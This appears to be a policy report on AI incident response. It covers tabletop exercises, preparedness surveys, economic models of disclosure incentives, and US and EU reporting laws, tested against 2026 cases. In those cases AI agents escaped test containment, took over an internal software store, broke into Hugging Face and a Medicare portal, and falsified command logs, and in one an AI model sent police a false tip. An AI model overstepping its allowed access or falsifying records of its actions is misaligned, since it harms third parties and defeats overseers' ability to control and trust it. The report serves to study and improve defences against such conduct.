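On 13 June 2024 CISA held its first AI exercise with private companies, at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. According to SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*, more than 50 experts spent four hours responding to a simulated cyberattack on an AI-enabled system. Washington Technology's *CISA conducts AI-driven cyber tabletop exercise with government and industry* (2024) lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia, the FBI and the NSA among the participants.

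CISA kept the details of the scenario secret, as organisers usually do, so outsiders do not know where the response broke down. The exercise's clearest benefit, reported in Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024), was helping CISA and the companies learn whom to contact in an AI incident. That is modest but useful, since ICANN lost time in 2009 looking for people to call.

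CISA planned to test its playbook in a second exercise after publishing it, but held that exercise before the playbook came out. In its announcement, CISA credited about 150 specialists from the two exercises, hosted by Microsoft and Scale AI, with shaping the text. The second exercise therefore helped CISA write the playbook but could not test the finished version.

The exercise covered only incidents that endanger an AI system or the information on it. CISA's playbook uses the same definition, which Raunak and Cihon borrowed for their category of AI cybersecurity incidents. The AI system was therefore always the victim in the exercise, whereas in the control incidents of 2026 it was the intruder.

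In-Q-Tel (2026), a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, reported to the NIST workshop in May that 95% of 169 AI incidents covered by the press between 1988 and 2021 involved no attacker. Those incidents predate today's AI agents, and press reports are a poor sample, but the figure suggests that exercises about attackers miss much of what goes wrong.

### Exercises for ministers, response teams and executives

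RAND Europe worked with AISI and Mila, a Canadian AI institute, on exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions in which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer the players' own government had funded, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second round, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, and the ministers lost their leverage over FlowGPT's developer.

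Players in all three countries had no agreed threshold for a crisis, so they debated whether they were in one when they should have been responding. They could not test FlowGPT independently and had to rely on what the developer chose to share. Acting against the developer also meant admitting that the government had backed a dangerous product. International negotiations moved too slowly to help. The players found specific advice for the most exposed organisations more useful than broad warnings or silence.

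They asked for agreed thresholds, independent testing capacity and regular information from developers. It is unclear how much of this the three governments have set up since. Later events support the findings. Australian officials misjudged the Medicare email that September, and the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face intrusion relied on OpenAI's own records.

RAND also runs a series called "Day After AGI", in which players act as senior members of the US National Security Council and recommend a response to a sudden AI crisis. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human abilities across most tasks.) The series has produced more proposals than measurements. In *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) used a scenario called "Viral Uplift" to propose better biological surveillance, monitoring of how AI capabilities spread, and playbooks for using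 both.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes an exercise closer to the events of 2026. Players received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier AI company, and later saw signs of foreign interference and weaknesses in infrastructure. But the players had a particular company to ask, while Hugging Face went a week without one.

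Computer emergency teams rehearse at a more practical level. In July 2025, Taiwan's team, TWCERT/CC, joined others from across the Asia-Pacific in a drill called "When Ransomware Meets Generative AI". The teams worked through their own procedures for an attack by criminals using AI (TWCERT/CC, 2025). TWCERT/CC also joined the August 2026 regional drill, which was about compromised remote-management software (TWCERT/CC, 2026). That drill came a month after the Hugging Face intrusion, but organisers had probably chosen the theme well before then.

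In October, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported that AI companies were preparing for a different problem, the political reaction to a disaster. They expect the disaster would most likely be a cyberattack that knocks out banking or the internet, according to Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a ‘catastrophic’ event insiders call inevitable* (2026). Companies have good reason to prepare for this, and rehearsing may show them which officials to call. But a company that rehearses mainly to protect its reputation may learn little about warning the owner of a server its agent has entered.

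### The delays that exercises skip

All these exercises are limited because the players know they are in one. The facilitator announces the event, so detection takes no time. Receipt takes no time either, because everyone hears the briefing together, including officials who might be on leave during a real incident. Players are probably also quicker and more candid about notification and action when no lawyer or shareholder will see the result.

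Exercises can show that nobody knows who may shut down a model, because a group of experienced people cannot easily hide their confusion. They are less likely to reveal that staff check a mailbox only once a day, because the person who checks it is rarely invited to take part.

An unannounced drill could measure receipt delay directly. An agency could send a harmless test notice to its own published security address in the middle of the night and record when someone able to act on it opens it. If Services Australia had tried this before September 2026, it might have found the 35-hour gap at almost no cost. The agency would need to repeat the drill on different days, because one quick response could be luck.

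### Surveys of preparedness

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, compared eight developers in November 2025. It found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Anthropic had promised to tell the US government if a model needed stronger protections, and Google DeepMind had said it aimed to share information about models that posed serious risks to the public. Both statements concerned what a model could do, and neither covered warning anyone about something a model had already done. For three Chinese companies, the institute cited national rules that require reports about unlawful content. Those rules would not obviously cover a break-in by an AI agent.

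Some companies also answered a questionnaire. OpenAI described formal response plans, escalation thresholds and on-call staff, and cited its successful withdrawal of an update that made GPT-4o too flattering. About seven months later, its on-call staff saw agents scanning the internal network and let the test continue. OpenAI's answer may have been accurate, but it did not show how staff would handle an unfamiliar event.

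Z.ai reported the most complete arrangements, including a live drill in the past year, a named incident commander and round-the-clock contacts in government. It also said it could return a model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours. These answers are self-reported, and the 12-hour figure cannot apply to downloaded copies of its open-weight models.

That same month Egan, Michaels and Withers reviewed the US government's readiness in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. They relied on expert judgment and gave no scores. They found gaps in the government's ability to see risks coming, change policy quickly and contain an incident. Their recommendations included regular exercises with companies and nonprofits, a permanent process for reviewing past incidents, and talks with other countries, including adversaries, about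 responding in real time. Eleven months later the White House was still designing a process for companies to report AI incidents, so the warning was well founded.

The incident response recommendations in these sources mostly cover what happens once someone has raised the alarm. After the Hugging Face intrusion, CNAS (2026) pointed out that developers may not monitor their models well enough to notice the harm those models do in the first place.

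The broadest survey is *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China. Researchers used public documents to rate 24 countries from S, the highest, through A to D, and described those rated S or A as having "relatively stable arrangements".

| Capacity | What a country needs for an A | Share rated S or A |
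|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | an official channel for AI incidents, a legal duty to report, and a published record of handling a case | about a quarter |
| Incident response | an emergency plan covering AI; evidence of coordination, review or recovery; and an exercise or a real response | about 40% |
| Cross-border notices and exercises | a multinational exercise with an AI scenario, and either a sharing agreement or a joint notice | under 30% |

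The survey's criteria are public and specific, which makes it easier to check than most. However, a "No" means only that the researchers found no evidence in their sources, so a government that publishes little will look unprepared. The researchers analyzed a sample of 24 countries and did not extend the results to others.

The incident response criteria do not measure speed. A country can earn an A with a plan that covers AI, a rule for coordination between agencies and one exercise, even if its officials would take a month to open a warning. The researchers count exercises like the July 2025 ransomware drill, although its scenario has little in common with an AI agent escaping from a test.

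Australia was among the 24 countries. The researchers stopped collecting evidence on 31 August, ten days before OpenAI emailed Services Australia. They counted only channels that specifically mention AI, whether or not anyone read them, so the agency's mailbox for cybersecurity tip-offs would not have qualified.

### Written response plans

*AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, is a detailed plan for preparation, detection, containment, recovery and review within a single organisation. In its sample table, the incident commander has the final say over declaring an incident or taking a model offline, and engineers carry out the shutdown. Legal and compliance staff are accountable for external communications, and the commander only advises on them.

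Giving one person authority over the shutdown should reduce the action delay. The notification delay could grow if lawyers have the final say over outside communications, because a candid notice can become evidence in a lawsuit. The table is only an example, and a company could let the commander send a short first warning without legal approval.

The coalition also advises organisations to look for causes in the data, the model, the infrastructure and company policy before returning a system to service. That step might have delayed OpenAI's restart of its tests in July, but only if staff had recognised a crashed software store as an AI incident. The closest incident type in the coalition's summary is an unsafe output, which does not describe an agent taking over a server.

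In July 2025, the White House told NIST to bring AI into incident response standards. At the workshop in May 2026, Raunak and Cihon were still asking whether existing guidance was sufficient. They proposed updating cybersecurity practice to cover attacks on AI and writing separate advice on misuse and malfunction. NIST and its partner agencies published their ten practices for control incidents that October, after the main incidents of the summer.

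Other researchers have planned for worse cases, in which people lose control of an AI system. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) urged developers and governments to build stronger safety cultures and design systems to be secure from the start. Gruetzemacher (2026) found very little work on what to do once an AI system is outside human control, and proposed a framework for containing and neutralising such a system and making infrastructure more resilient. In the 2026 cases, the companies could still stop their agents once they knew what was happening, so these plans mostly address a problem that defenders have not yet faced.

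A proposal its author posted online for criticism is closer to the 2026 cases because it divides the first 72 hours among different responders. In the first six hours, the developer saves the logs and pauses the model where possible. By hour 24, an independent evaluator checks the developer's account. By hour 48, officials decide whom to warn and whether to restrict the model. During the third day, the public hears that an investigation is under way.

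### Testing the 72-hour proposal

The proposal would have done little for Hugging Face. The company locked out the agents on 13 July and told the public on 16 July, so it roughly met the 72-hour timetable without any such plan, but finding the culprit still took until 20 July. The proposal assumes that the developer knows its model has done something odd, and OpenAI did not know. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, calls the intrusion the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved organisation from start to finish. A plan for such cases needs a role for the victim, which may be the only party that has noticed a problem.

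The Medicare break-in is a better test because the developer found it. If the 72 hours had begun on 12 August, when OpenAI recorded the break-in internally, the delays would have changed as follows.

| Delay | What happened | With the 72-hour proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | at most 54 days | unchanged |
| Notification of the agency | at least 29 days | about 2 days |
| Receipt | 35 hours 30 minutes | similar, or longer over a weekend |
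| Confirming the flaw | 4 days | probably similar |

The proposal would have shortened the notification delay by about 27 days, but it would not have made anyone read the mailbox sooner. A notice sent on Friday 14 August might have waited until Monday. A contact agreed in advance would have fixed that, and the proposal calls for setting up secure channels before an incident.

The independent check by hour 24 looks unrealistic. The outside researchers who studied the Hugging Face intrusion needed more than two weeks to get most of the relevant transcripts. If officials had waited for a check like that before warning Services Australia, they would have lost much of the 27-day gain.

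The developer should therefore warn the victim during the first six hours, while saving the logs, and let the evaluator check the details afterwards.

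## Theory: why defenders hold back information

A developer that has promised to warn victims within six hours may still find, when an incident happens, that staying silent is in its interest. Economists began to model this problem in computer security in the early 2000s. Their models leave out confusion and unread mailboxes, so they explain only part of the delays of 2026. But they show why a well-run company may share too little and which rules might lead it to share more.

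### The reporting decision

Suppose a company knows something about an incident that others could use. If it considers only its own interests, it reports when

B + p × F > L + R + T

B is the company's own benefit from reporting, such as access to the victim's logs. F is the fine for staying silent and p is the chance that someone finds out, so p × F is the expected penalty that the company avoids by reporting. The costs on the right are the extra legal liability from reporting (L), damage to the company's reputation (R) and staff time (T). The formula omits the benefit to everyone else, which may be the largest figure.

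For example, suppose a developer finds one of its agents on a stranger's server. A prompt warning would save the server's owner $900,000. The developer would gain $60,000 from reporting, but it expects $200,000 in extra liability, $150,000 in lost business and $50,000 in staff time. Reporting would leave it $340,000 worse off, so it stays silent. Society loses far more than the developer saves, because damages only move money from the developer to the owner, and lost customers mostly go to a competitor.

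Three kinds of rule could change a company's decision to withhold information. Fines make withholding it more expensive. Safe harbours protect a company from some legal consequences if it reports promptly and candidly. Anonymity rules keep the company's name from the public.

| Rule | Benefit plus expected fine | Cost of reporting | Does the developer report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $60,000 | $400,000 | no |
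| $2 million fine with a 10% chance of discovery | $260,000 | $400,000 | no |
| Safe harbour that removes the extra liability | $60,000 | $200,000 | no |
| Anonymity that protects its reputation | $60,000 | $250,000 | no |
| Fine and safe harbour | $260,000 | $200,000 | yes |
| Safe harbour and anonymity | $60,000 | $50,000 | yes |

A fine could work alone if it were large enough, but it would have to exceed $3.4 million if the chance of discovery were 10%, and $34 million if it were 1%. Fines are therefore weakest when the victim has noticed nothing, as in the Medicare case, where a fine alone would have given OpenAI little reason to send its email.

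A safe harbour works even for incidents that nobody would otherwise have discovered. But if it blocked every claim, the server's owner would lose the right to compensation. A narrower rule would stop plaintiffs from using the report as evidence but let them sue on other evidence. Anonymity also has a drawback, because a victim needs to know whom to call. A developer could give its name to the victim and ask a CERT to keep it from the public, although people may guess the name if the case is unusual.

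Fines can also discourage companies from looking for incidents. Suppose the fine applies only to incidents a company knows about. With the fine and the safe harbour together, the developer loses $140,000 on each incident it finds and reports but nothing on those it never finds, so it has a reason to leave its old transcripts unread. With the safe harbour and anonymity instead, it gains $10,000 on each incident it finds and reports. A fine might therefore shorten notification delay but lengthen detection delay, which was probably already the longer of the two in the Medicare case. A regulator could counter this by requiring regular searches as well as reports.

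The developers in the 2026 cases did eventually report, so the formula matters most for timing. A company choosing between reporting today and reporting tomorrow gets better facts and a more careful draft by waiting, while the victim bears most of the risk. Without a deadline, the company loses little by waiting unless it fears a leak.

### Sharing between firms

A company's benefit from sharing also depends on how other companies respond. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two firms that spend money to protect their data. Each firm's chance of a breach falls as it spends more and as the other firm shares more of what it has learned from its own spending. Each firm tries to minimise its expected loss plus its spending. The model assumes that neither firm profits when someone hacks the other and that sharing has no direct cost, so neither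 rivalry nor embarrassment can explain how much the firms share.

In the simplest version, shared knowledge replaces a firm's own spending dollar for dollar. Suppose each firm would spend $100 on its own. If both share half of what they know, each can spend about $67 and be as secure as before, because it receives $33 worth of knowledge from the other. But if one firm shares nothing while the other still shares half, the firm that shares nothing does better. Its partner has to spend the full $100 and passes on $50 worth of knowledge, so the first firm spends only $50. The partner can make the same calculation, so both end up sharing nothing and spending $100. Gordon and colleagues conclude that if firms can choose how much to share, this is the only equilibrium, meaning an outcome in which neither firm gains by changing only its own choice.

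If an outside body forces the firms to share, their total costs always fall, but they may not become more secure. In one of the paper's examples, a firm that receives shared information cuts its security spending from 1.70 to 1.56 units, and its chance of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm is still better off because it saves more on security than it adds in expected losses.

Gordon and colleagues propose that the sharing body charge each member for the losses the others actually suffer, and pay back a fixed sum equal to the losses it would expect under full sharing. Each member would then treat the others' losses as its own. The body would need to know every member's possible losses and how spending reduces them, which Gordon and colleagues treat as an extreme case. Nobody could currently estimate those figures for AI incidents.

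The evidence for the model is thin. The paper cites a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company notified nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it notified an ISAC. Those figures fit the model's prediction, but fear of lawsuits would produce the same result. The model describes firms that hold back know-how, such as a better way to contain agents, because a rival could use it to save money. It does not explain why OpenAI took 29 days to notify Services Australia, which is not a rival.

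Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reach a more optimistic result by adding customers to the model. Two competing firms choose how much to invest in security and how much information to share, then set their prices. Sharing has a "leakage cost", because news of a firm's breaches may get out and frighten its customers. But customers also trust a firm more if they know a competitor is sharing security information with it.

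In this model, when one firm shares or invests more, the other does too. Larger firms share more because they spread the benefit over more sales. Firms also share more when their products are close substitutes, because better security lets them avoid some price-cutting. They never share everything, because the model assumes that a little sharing is profitable and complete sharing is not. If customers do not reward sharing, the firms share nothing.

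Leaks were a problem at the time. In January 2003 a security company, Next Generation Software Services, accused the American CERT of passing the company's vulnerability reports to third parties, and cut ties with it. Gal-Or and Ghose also describe a hacker who intercepted CERT documents about a flaw in Sun Microsystems software and posted the details on a public mailing list. An intermediary that removes names before passing reports on would lower the leakage cost, and in this model its members would share more.

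The two papers disagree about whether sharing information leads firms to spend more or less on security, and neither settles the question because both are theoretical. The answer depends on whether customers notice the sharing. Businesses that buy AI models may well prefer a developer that cooperates on security. But the Philadelphia police were not looking to buy an AI model when Claude sent them a false tip, so a developer cannot count on winning sales by warning people like them.

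### Setting a deadline

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models how quickly a vendor fixes a privately reported flaw. A public body such as CERT/CC sets the length of the embargo, and the vendor chooses when to release the patch. The vendor bears only part of its users' losses, so it tends to patch later than would be best for everyone. The public body can get the vendor to patch sooner by shortening the embargo.

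Suppose users lose $10,000 a day while a flaw is secret, and the vendor bears a fifth of that, or $2,000. If delaying the repair saves the vendor $5,000 a day, it waits. If publication raises users' losses to $100,000 a day, the vendor's share rises to $20,000, which is more than it saves by waiting, so it has reason to hurry. The public body therefore wants a deadline short enough to push the vendor to start the repair and long enough for it to finish before publication. In the model, a longer embargo does not always lead to a better patch.

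The study of CERT/CC records described earlier supports the assumption that vendors respond to exposure, but it does not show which deadline is best.

Only an outsider who knows about the problem and can threaten to publish it can set a deadline of this kind. In the Medicare case only OpenAI knew, so nobody could set a deadline for the company. Hugging Face knew about its own intruder but could not set a deadline for a company it had not yet identified.

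### Weakest link, best shot and total effort

Economists distinguish shared tasks by how individual efforts combine. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding*, which builds on work by the economist Jack Hirshleifer, illustrates this with the defence of a city. If the strength of a single wall depends on the builders' combined labour, the defence depends on total effort. If the enemy will attack the wall at its lowest point, the defence depends on the weakest link. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, the defence depends on the best shot.

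An AI incident response combines all three.

| Part of the response | Closest type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | best shot | one defender who notices is enough |
| Attribution | weakest link, unless the developer finds the event itself | someone has to match the victim's logs with the developer's records |
| Notification and receipt | weakest link | one unread mailbox can stop the warning |
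| Stopping a hosted model | best shot | the developer can switch it off alone |
| Repairing many computers | total effort | each repaired machine reduces the harm a little |
| Blocking a worm's domain names | weakest link | one missed name may be enough for the worm's author |

In Varian's model, each defender weighs its own benefit from a reliable system against its own cost of effort. Whether reliability depends on the defenders' total effort or only on the largest single effort, the defender with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the others free-ride, so there is too little effort overall. Sometimes the defender with the most to lose does the work even though another could do it at a lower cost. The July intrusion resembles this last case, since OpenAI had the transcripts but Hugging Face detected the agents first.

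In a weakest-link task, a defender gains nothing by working harder than the least motivated participant, so that participant sets the standard for everyone. Adding defenders makes the system less reliable, since each new one may be less careful than all the others. This is a reason to keep the chain between a developer and a victim short. If a notice passes through five offices and each handles it properly 95% of the time, it gets through only 77% of the time. Each office also adds delay, even when it does its job.

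The best legal rule depends on the task. For total-effort tasks, Varian finds that the party who can prevent a failure at the lowest cost should pay a fine equal to everyone else's losses. The same reasoning suggests that developers should pay for late detection, since they hold the transcripts. For weakest-link tasks, making one party pay for every failure does not work in general. Instead, a court or regulator has to set a standard of care for everyone and charge only those who fall below it. For receipt delay, the standard might require someone to read the security mailbox every few hours, including on weekends. Varian also warns that overly generous compensation could tempt some people to get injured on purpose.

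Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, shows that assigning several people to a task that any one of them could complete can make failure more likely, because each relies on the others. Suppose one analyst working alone catches 90% of intrusions. If two share the job and each relaxes enough to catch only 60%, together they catch 84%, assuming their misses are independent. Making one person responsible for each log would avoid this, and a second person could check a sample.

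### When more reports slow the response

The models above treat extra information as helpful, but someone has to read it. Suppose an organisation's systems record 10,000 anomalies, of which 10 are real incidents. A test catches 90% of the real ones and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. It produces about 109 alerts, of which 9 are real and about 100 are false. Although the test sounds accurate, only about one alert in twelve is a real incident.

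If each alert takes four hours to check and four analysts work eight-hour days, they need about 14 working days to clear the list. If they take the alerts in random order, a real incident waits about seven working days on average. If the organisation makes the test more sensitive, so that it catches 99% of real incidents but raises false alarms on 5% of the others, the test produces about 509 alerts. The analysts then find roughly one more real incident, but real incidents wait about 32 working days on average.

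A large fine can have the same effect across an industry. Suppose filing a report costs a company $20,000, and failing to report a reportable incident carries an expected fine of $1 million. The company should report any event with more than a 2% chance of being reportable. The authority receiving these reports would have to find the serious ones among dozens of harmless ones. Mengesha, in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, adds that false alarms erode credibility and create pressure to relax standards, while missed alarms let harm build up unnoticed.

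Improving the sorting would usually be better than discouraging reports. If the 109 alerts went through a second test with the same accuracy, and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, about nine alerts would remain, eight of them real. One more incident would be missed. The second test could be a short form that asks for the server address, the time and any evidence that an agent acted without instructions. A person filing a vague report just to be safe would have trouble completing it.

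### Agreements made in advance

Precommitment means binding oneself in advance to do something one might not choose to do later. It can help with the reporting decision because, before an incident, a company does not know whether it will be giving the warning or receiving it. In the earlier example, warning the server's owner cost the developer $340,000 and was worth $900,000 to the owner. If two companies are equally likely to be in either position, each expects to gain $280,000 per incident from a mutual promise to warn. Once an incident happens, the company at fault would rather break the promise, so the two need to make it binding beforehand.

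This reasoning works for companies that could each need a warning from the other, such as two AI developers or a developer and a cloud provider. It is much weaker for a police department or a hobby wiki, which run no agents that might break into OpenAI. A developer gets little in return for promising to warn such organizations, so they depend more on the law.

Mengesha argues that frontier developers' safety policies concentrate on prevention and neglect what companies and governments would do together if prevention failed. Preparation benefits society broadly, but a few firms bear the costs, and vague plans leave managers more room to bargain. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies file "if-then" plans for a set of scenarios. Each plan would state what triggers action, what the organisation would do and what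 resources it has set aside. A company might also post a bond that it would lose if it failed to act when its own trigger was met.

The paper supports this partly with experiments on climate agreements. Cooperation collapsed when players did not know where a catastrophic threshold lay, even though they understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate. Ministers in RAND's exercises had a similar difficulty when they lacked an agreed definition of a crisis. But the experiments tested uncertainty about a threshold, not a registry. A bond has the same weakness as a fine, because the company loses it only if somebody learns that the trigger was met.

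Committing first can also encourage or discourage cooperation. Gal-Or and Ghose find that firms share more when they join a sharing group one after another, because the first commits to a level of sharing and the second responds. In Varian's total-effort model, the first mover may commit to doing nothing and leave the work to others. A public promise therefore helps only if it sets a minimum that others can see.

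Simon, who studied disaster communication before turning to AI agents, helped Israeli and Jordanian responders write a joint procedure for using social media in emergencies. They also held a cross-border exercise with a simulated earthquake, in which the team that used social media found 95.45% of the casualties and the team that used conventional methods found 86.36%. Those percentages match 21 and 19 people out of 22, so the difference may have been only two people. The exercise did not compare responders with and without an agreed procedure.

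The example is useful because independent organisations in two countries wrote the procedure by consensus, without a common superior who could order them to follow it. Simon wants AI laboratories, cloud providers and regulators to agree in the same way on what counts as a reportable incident, how to preserve evidence and when outsiders may see it. OpenAI has published its own disclosure framework, but Simon points out that one company's rules are no substitute for a standard that all the affected organisations have adopted. The comparison is limited because rescuers can speak freely when nobody is to blame for an earthquake, while a developer whose agent has broken into a server may face a lawsuit.

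### Plans for events nobody foresaw

A plan can fit the next incident badly, as Australia's hacking procedures did when the Medicare email arrived. Even a plan written for the right kind of event can slow people down if they have to wait for permission to use it, as GIFCT's members did after the Buffalo shooting.

Mengesha acknowledges similar risks. A registry's scenarios may be too narrow to cover an unexpected combination of events, or too numerous for anyone to prepare for properly. Companies may treat a filed plan as sufficient preparation, or file plans they have neither the ability nor the intention to carry out. Mengesha recommends starting early, reviewing the plans regularly and holding exercises, arguing that an imperfect arrangement now is better than a perfect one later. That is reasonable for a list of contacts but less convincing for detailed instructions, because a responder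 who follows the wrong instructions may lose more time than one who has none.

Mengesha also recommends robust decision making, in which planners test actions against hundreds of possible futures and look for ones that work in most of them. By that standard, the best things to settle in advance are those that apply to any type of incident, such as whom to call, who may stop a model and how soon to tell the victim. Responders can work out the cause afterwards.

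OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for serious alerts is of this kind, since responders can pause an activity before they recognise what is happening. With the false alarms in the earlier example, they might pause as many as 100 harmless activities to catch nine real incidents. A company can easily accept that for internal tests, but it might not accept the same rule for a product with millions of users.

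## Reporting laws tested against the 2026 incidents

OpenAI can give its staff 30 minutes to pause a suspicious activity, but only a law can make a company tell outsiders by a set deadline. By December 2026, California and the European Union had such laws in force for frontier developers, and New York and Illinois had passed similar ones that take effect at the start of 2027. According to Fischer and Presta, no US federal law clearly requires a developer to report that its agent has broken out of a test.

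### Who must report, to whom and how fast

California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. The Act sets no reporting deadline in days, but a voluntary code of practice does. Developers can follow the code to show that they comply with the Act, and OpenAI has signed it.

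| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | developers of frontier models | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | death, injury, very large losses, or certain deception by a model |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | large frontier developers | state government | 72 hours | essentially California's |
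| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | large frontier developers | state government | 72 hours | essentially California's |
| EU AI Act | developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "without undue delay" | death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental rights, serious harm to property or the environment |
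| EU code of practice | developers that signed it | AI Office | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | the Act's harms and serious cybersecurity breaches |

These reports go to governments. California's Office of Emergency Services may share a report with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but SB 53 does not require anyone to tell a server's owner that an AI agent has been inside it.

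### The words that decide the Hugging Face case

Californian officials said that the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, while OpenAI notified the EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. The difference depends on a few phrases in each law.

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that leads to physical harm. The second is harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The third is a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and the fourth is a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls.

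The intrusion looks like a loss of control, but it injured nobody, so the words "death or bodily injury" exclude it. The damage was far below $1 billion. Gomez, Harré and colleagues point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (2026) that only the deception clause doesn't require confirmed harm. A stricter official might have relied on that clause, because some of the agents falsified records of their commands. But the deception must also show a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the falsifications that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests.

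The AI Act sets no minimum number of casualties, but it defines a serious incident by four kinds of harm, and data theft from a company that hosts AI models does not clearly fit any of them. The European Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches, but they are not binding, so Fischer and Presta consider it unclear whether OpenAI had to report. How far the Act covers unreleased models, such as the research prototype behind most of the attack, is also debatable. OpenAI did report, but by mid-October the AI Office had judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation, which may show whether the wording of the guidelines has any practical effect.

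Gomez and colleagues criticise both laws for requiring reports only after harm has occurred. A developer may see a model's weights being stolen but never learn what the thief did with them. For such cases they prefer the approach of the World Health Organization's rules, which require governments to report even a single case of smallpox. They also note that a breach that affected 10,000 users and caused documented psychological harm would fall below California's reporting threshold.

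California's phrase "a single incident" leaves another gap, because nobody adds up related events. If agents broke into a thousand companies separately and cost each of them $2 million, the total would be $2 billion, but no single break-in would come close to the threshold. EU rules for financial firms, known as DORA, require them to combine computer incidents that share a cause. DORA also uses moderate thresholds, such as more than 100,000 affected clients, an outage of over 24 hours or a loss above €100,000. Hugging Face's intruders stole data for up to two days and ten hours, so a duration test of this kind would probably have covered the incident.

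Officials in New York and Illinois will soon have to interpret nearly the same definition. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that how California implements SB 53 will have consequences well beyond the state.

### The two cases under each rule

The table shows when a report would have been due under each rule if that rule had covered the event. Deadlines run from when OpenAI learned of its own role, which was on 20 July for Hugging Face and by 12 August for the Medicare portal.

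| Rule | Hugging Face: covered? | Report due | Medicare: covered? | Report due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | no, according to state officials | 4 August | no, since it injured nobody | 27 August |
| New York and Illinois, if already in force | no | 23 July | no | 15 August |
| EU code of practice | disputed | 25 July | doubtful | 17 August |
| What OpenAI did | | public statement, 21 July | | email to the agency, 10 September |

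A broader threshold would not have sped up the Hugging Face notice, because OpenAI's public statement came two days before even the 72-hour deadline. It also would not have shortened the week Hugging Face spent looking for the culprit, because OpenAI could not report what it did not know.

In the Medicare case, a broader threshold would have produced a report 14 to 26 days before OpenAI's email. But the report would have gone to officials in California, New York, Illinois or the EU, and would have reached the Australian government only if someone forwarded it. None of the rules would have shortened the 54-day delay in detection, because their reporting deadlines start only when a company discovers an incident.

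A reporting law could have made the most difference in early July. OpenAI discovered on 5 July that its agents had taken over Artifactory, its internal software store. With a 72-hour reporting deadline, an official would have had the report by 8 July, the day the agents got out again and three days before they first took data from Hugging Face. A five-day deadline would have fallen on 10 July, and a 15-day deadline on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had locked the agents out.

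Such a report would have helped only if the official had read it promptly and asked OpenAI whether it was safe to restart the tests. None of the state laws clearly gives an official the power to stop a test. But a question from outside might have drawn the restart to the attention of someone at OpenAI who understood what the agents were doing.

### The ten federal practices

The practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. They are voluntary and mainly meant for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision.

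Several of the recommended practices address mistakes from the summer. The agencies advise developers to confine communication between agents to intended channels, which would have ruled out the message board in Artifactory. They recommend a strict list of permitted network addresses, which would have kept Anthropic's model away from the real visa form. They also ask for instructions that state a task's limits. Anthropic's instructions did not mention submitting forms when its model sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police. Practice 7 is to verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work. OpenAI had repaired its software before the restart on 7 July, but the agents found another way out within a day.

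The last three practices, on reporting, ask developers to coordinate with affected parties (practice 8), notify the government (practice 9) and share information publicly (practice 10). Hoefer notes that the document also creates channels for reporting incidents and near misses to the three agencies. Practice 8 fills the largest gap in the state and EU rules, because it concerns the people whose systems an agent has entered, but developers are not legally required to follow it.

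Reporting comes last in the list, after recovery, although the agencies ask organisations to apply the practices throughout an incident. A tired responder working down the checklist could easily follow the order literally, and investigate, shut down the agents and repair the developer's systems before warning a victim. This is close to what OpenAI planned in the Medicare case.

Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The agencies do ask developers to open channels for affected outsiders to report incidents, which would give the owner of a hobby wiki a place to report one. Existing security guidance also covers how to lock out an intruder and replace stolen passwords, and Hugging Face did both.

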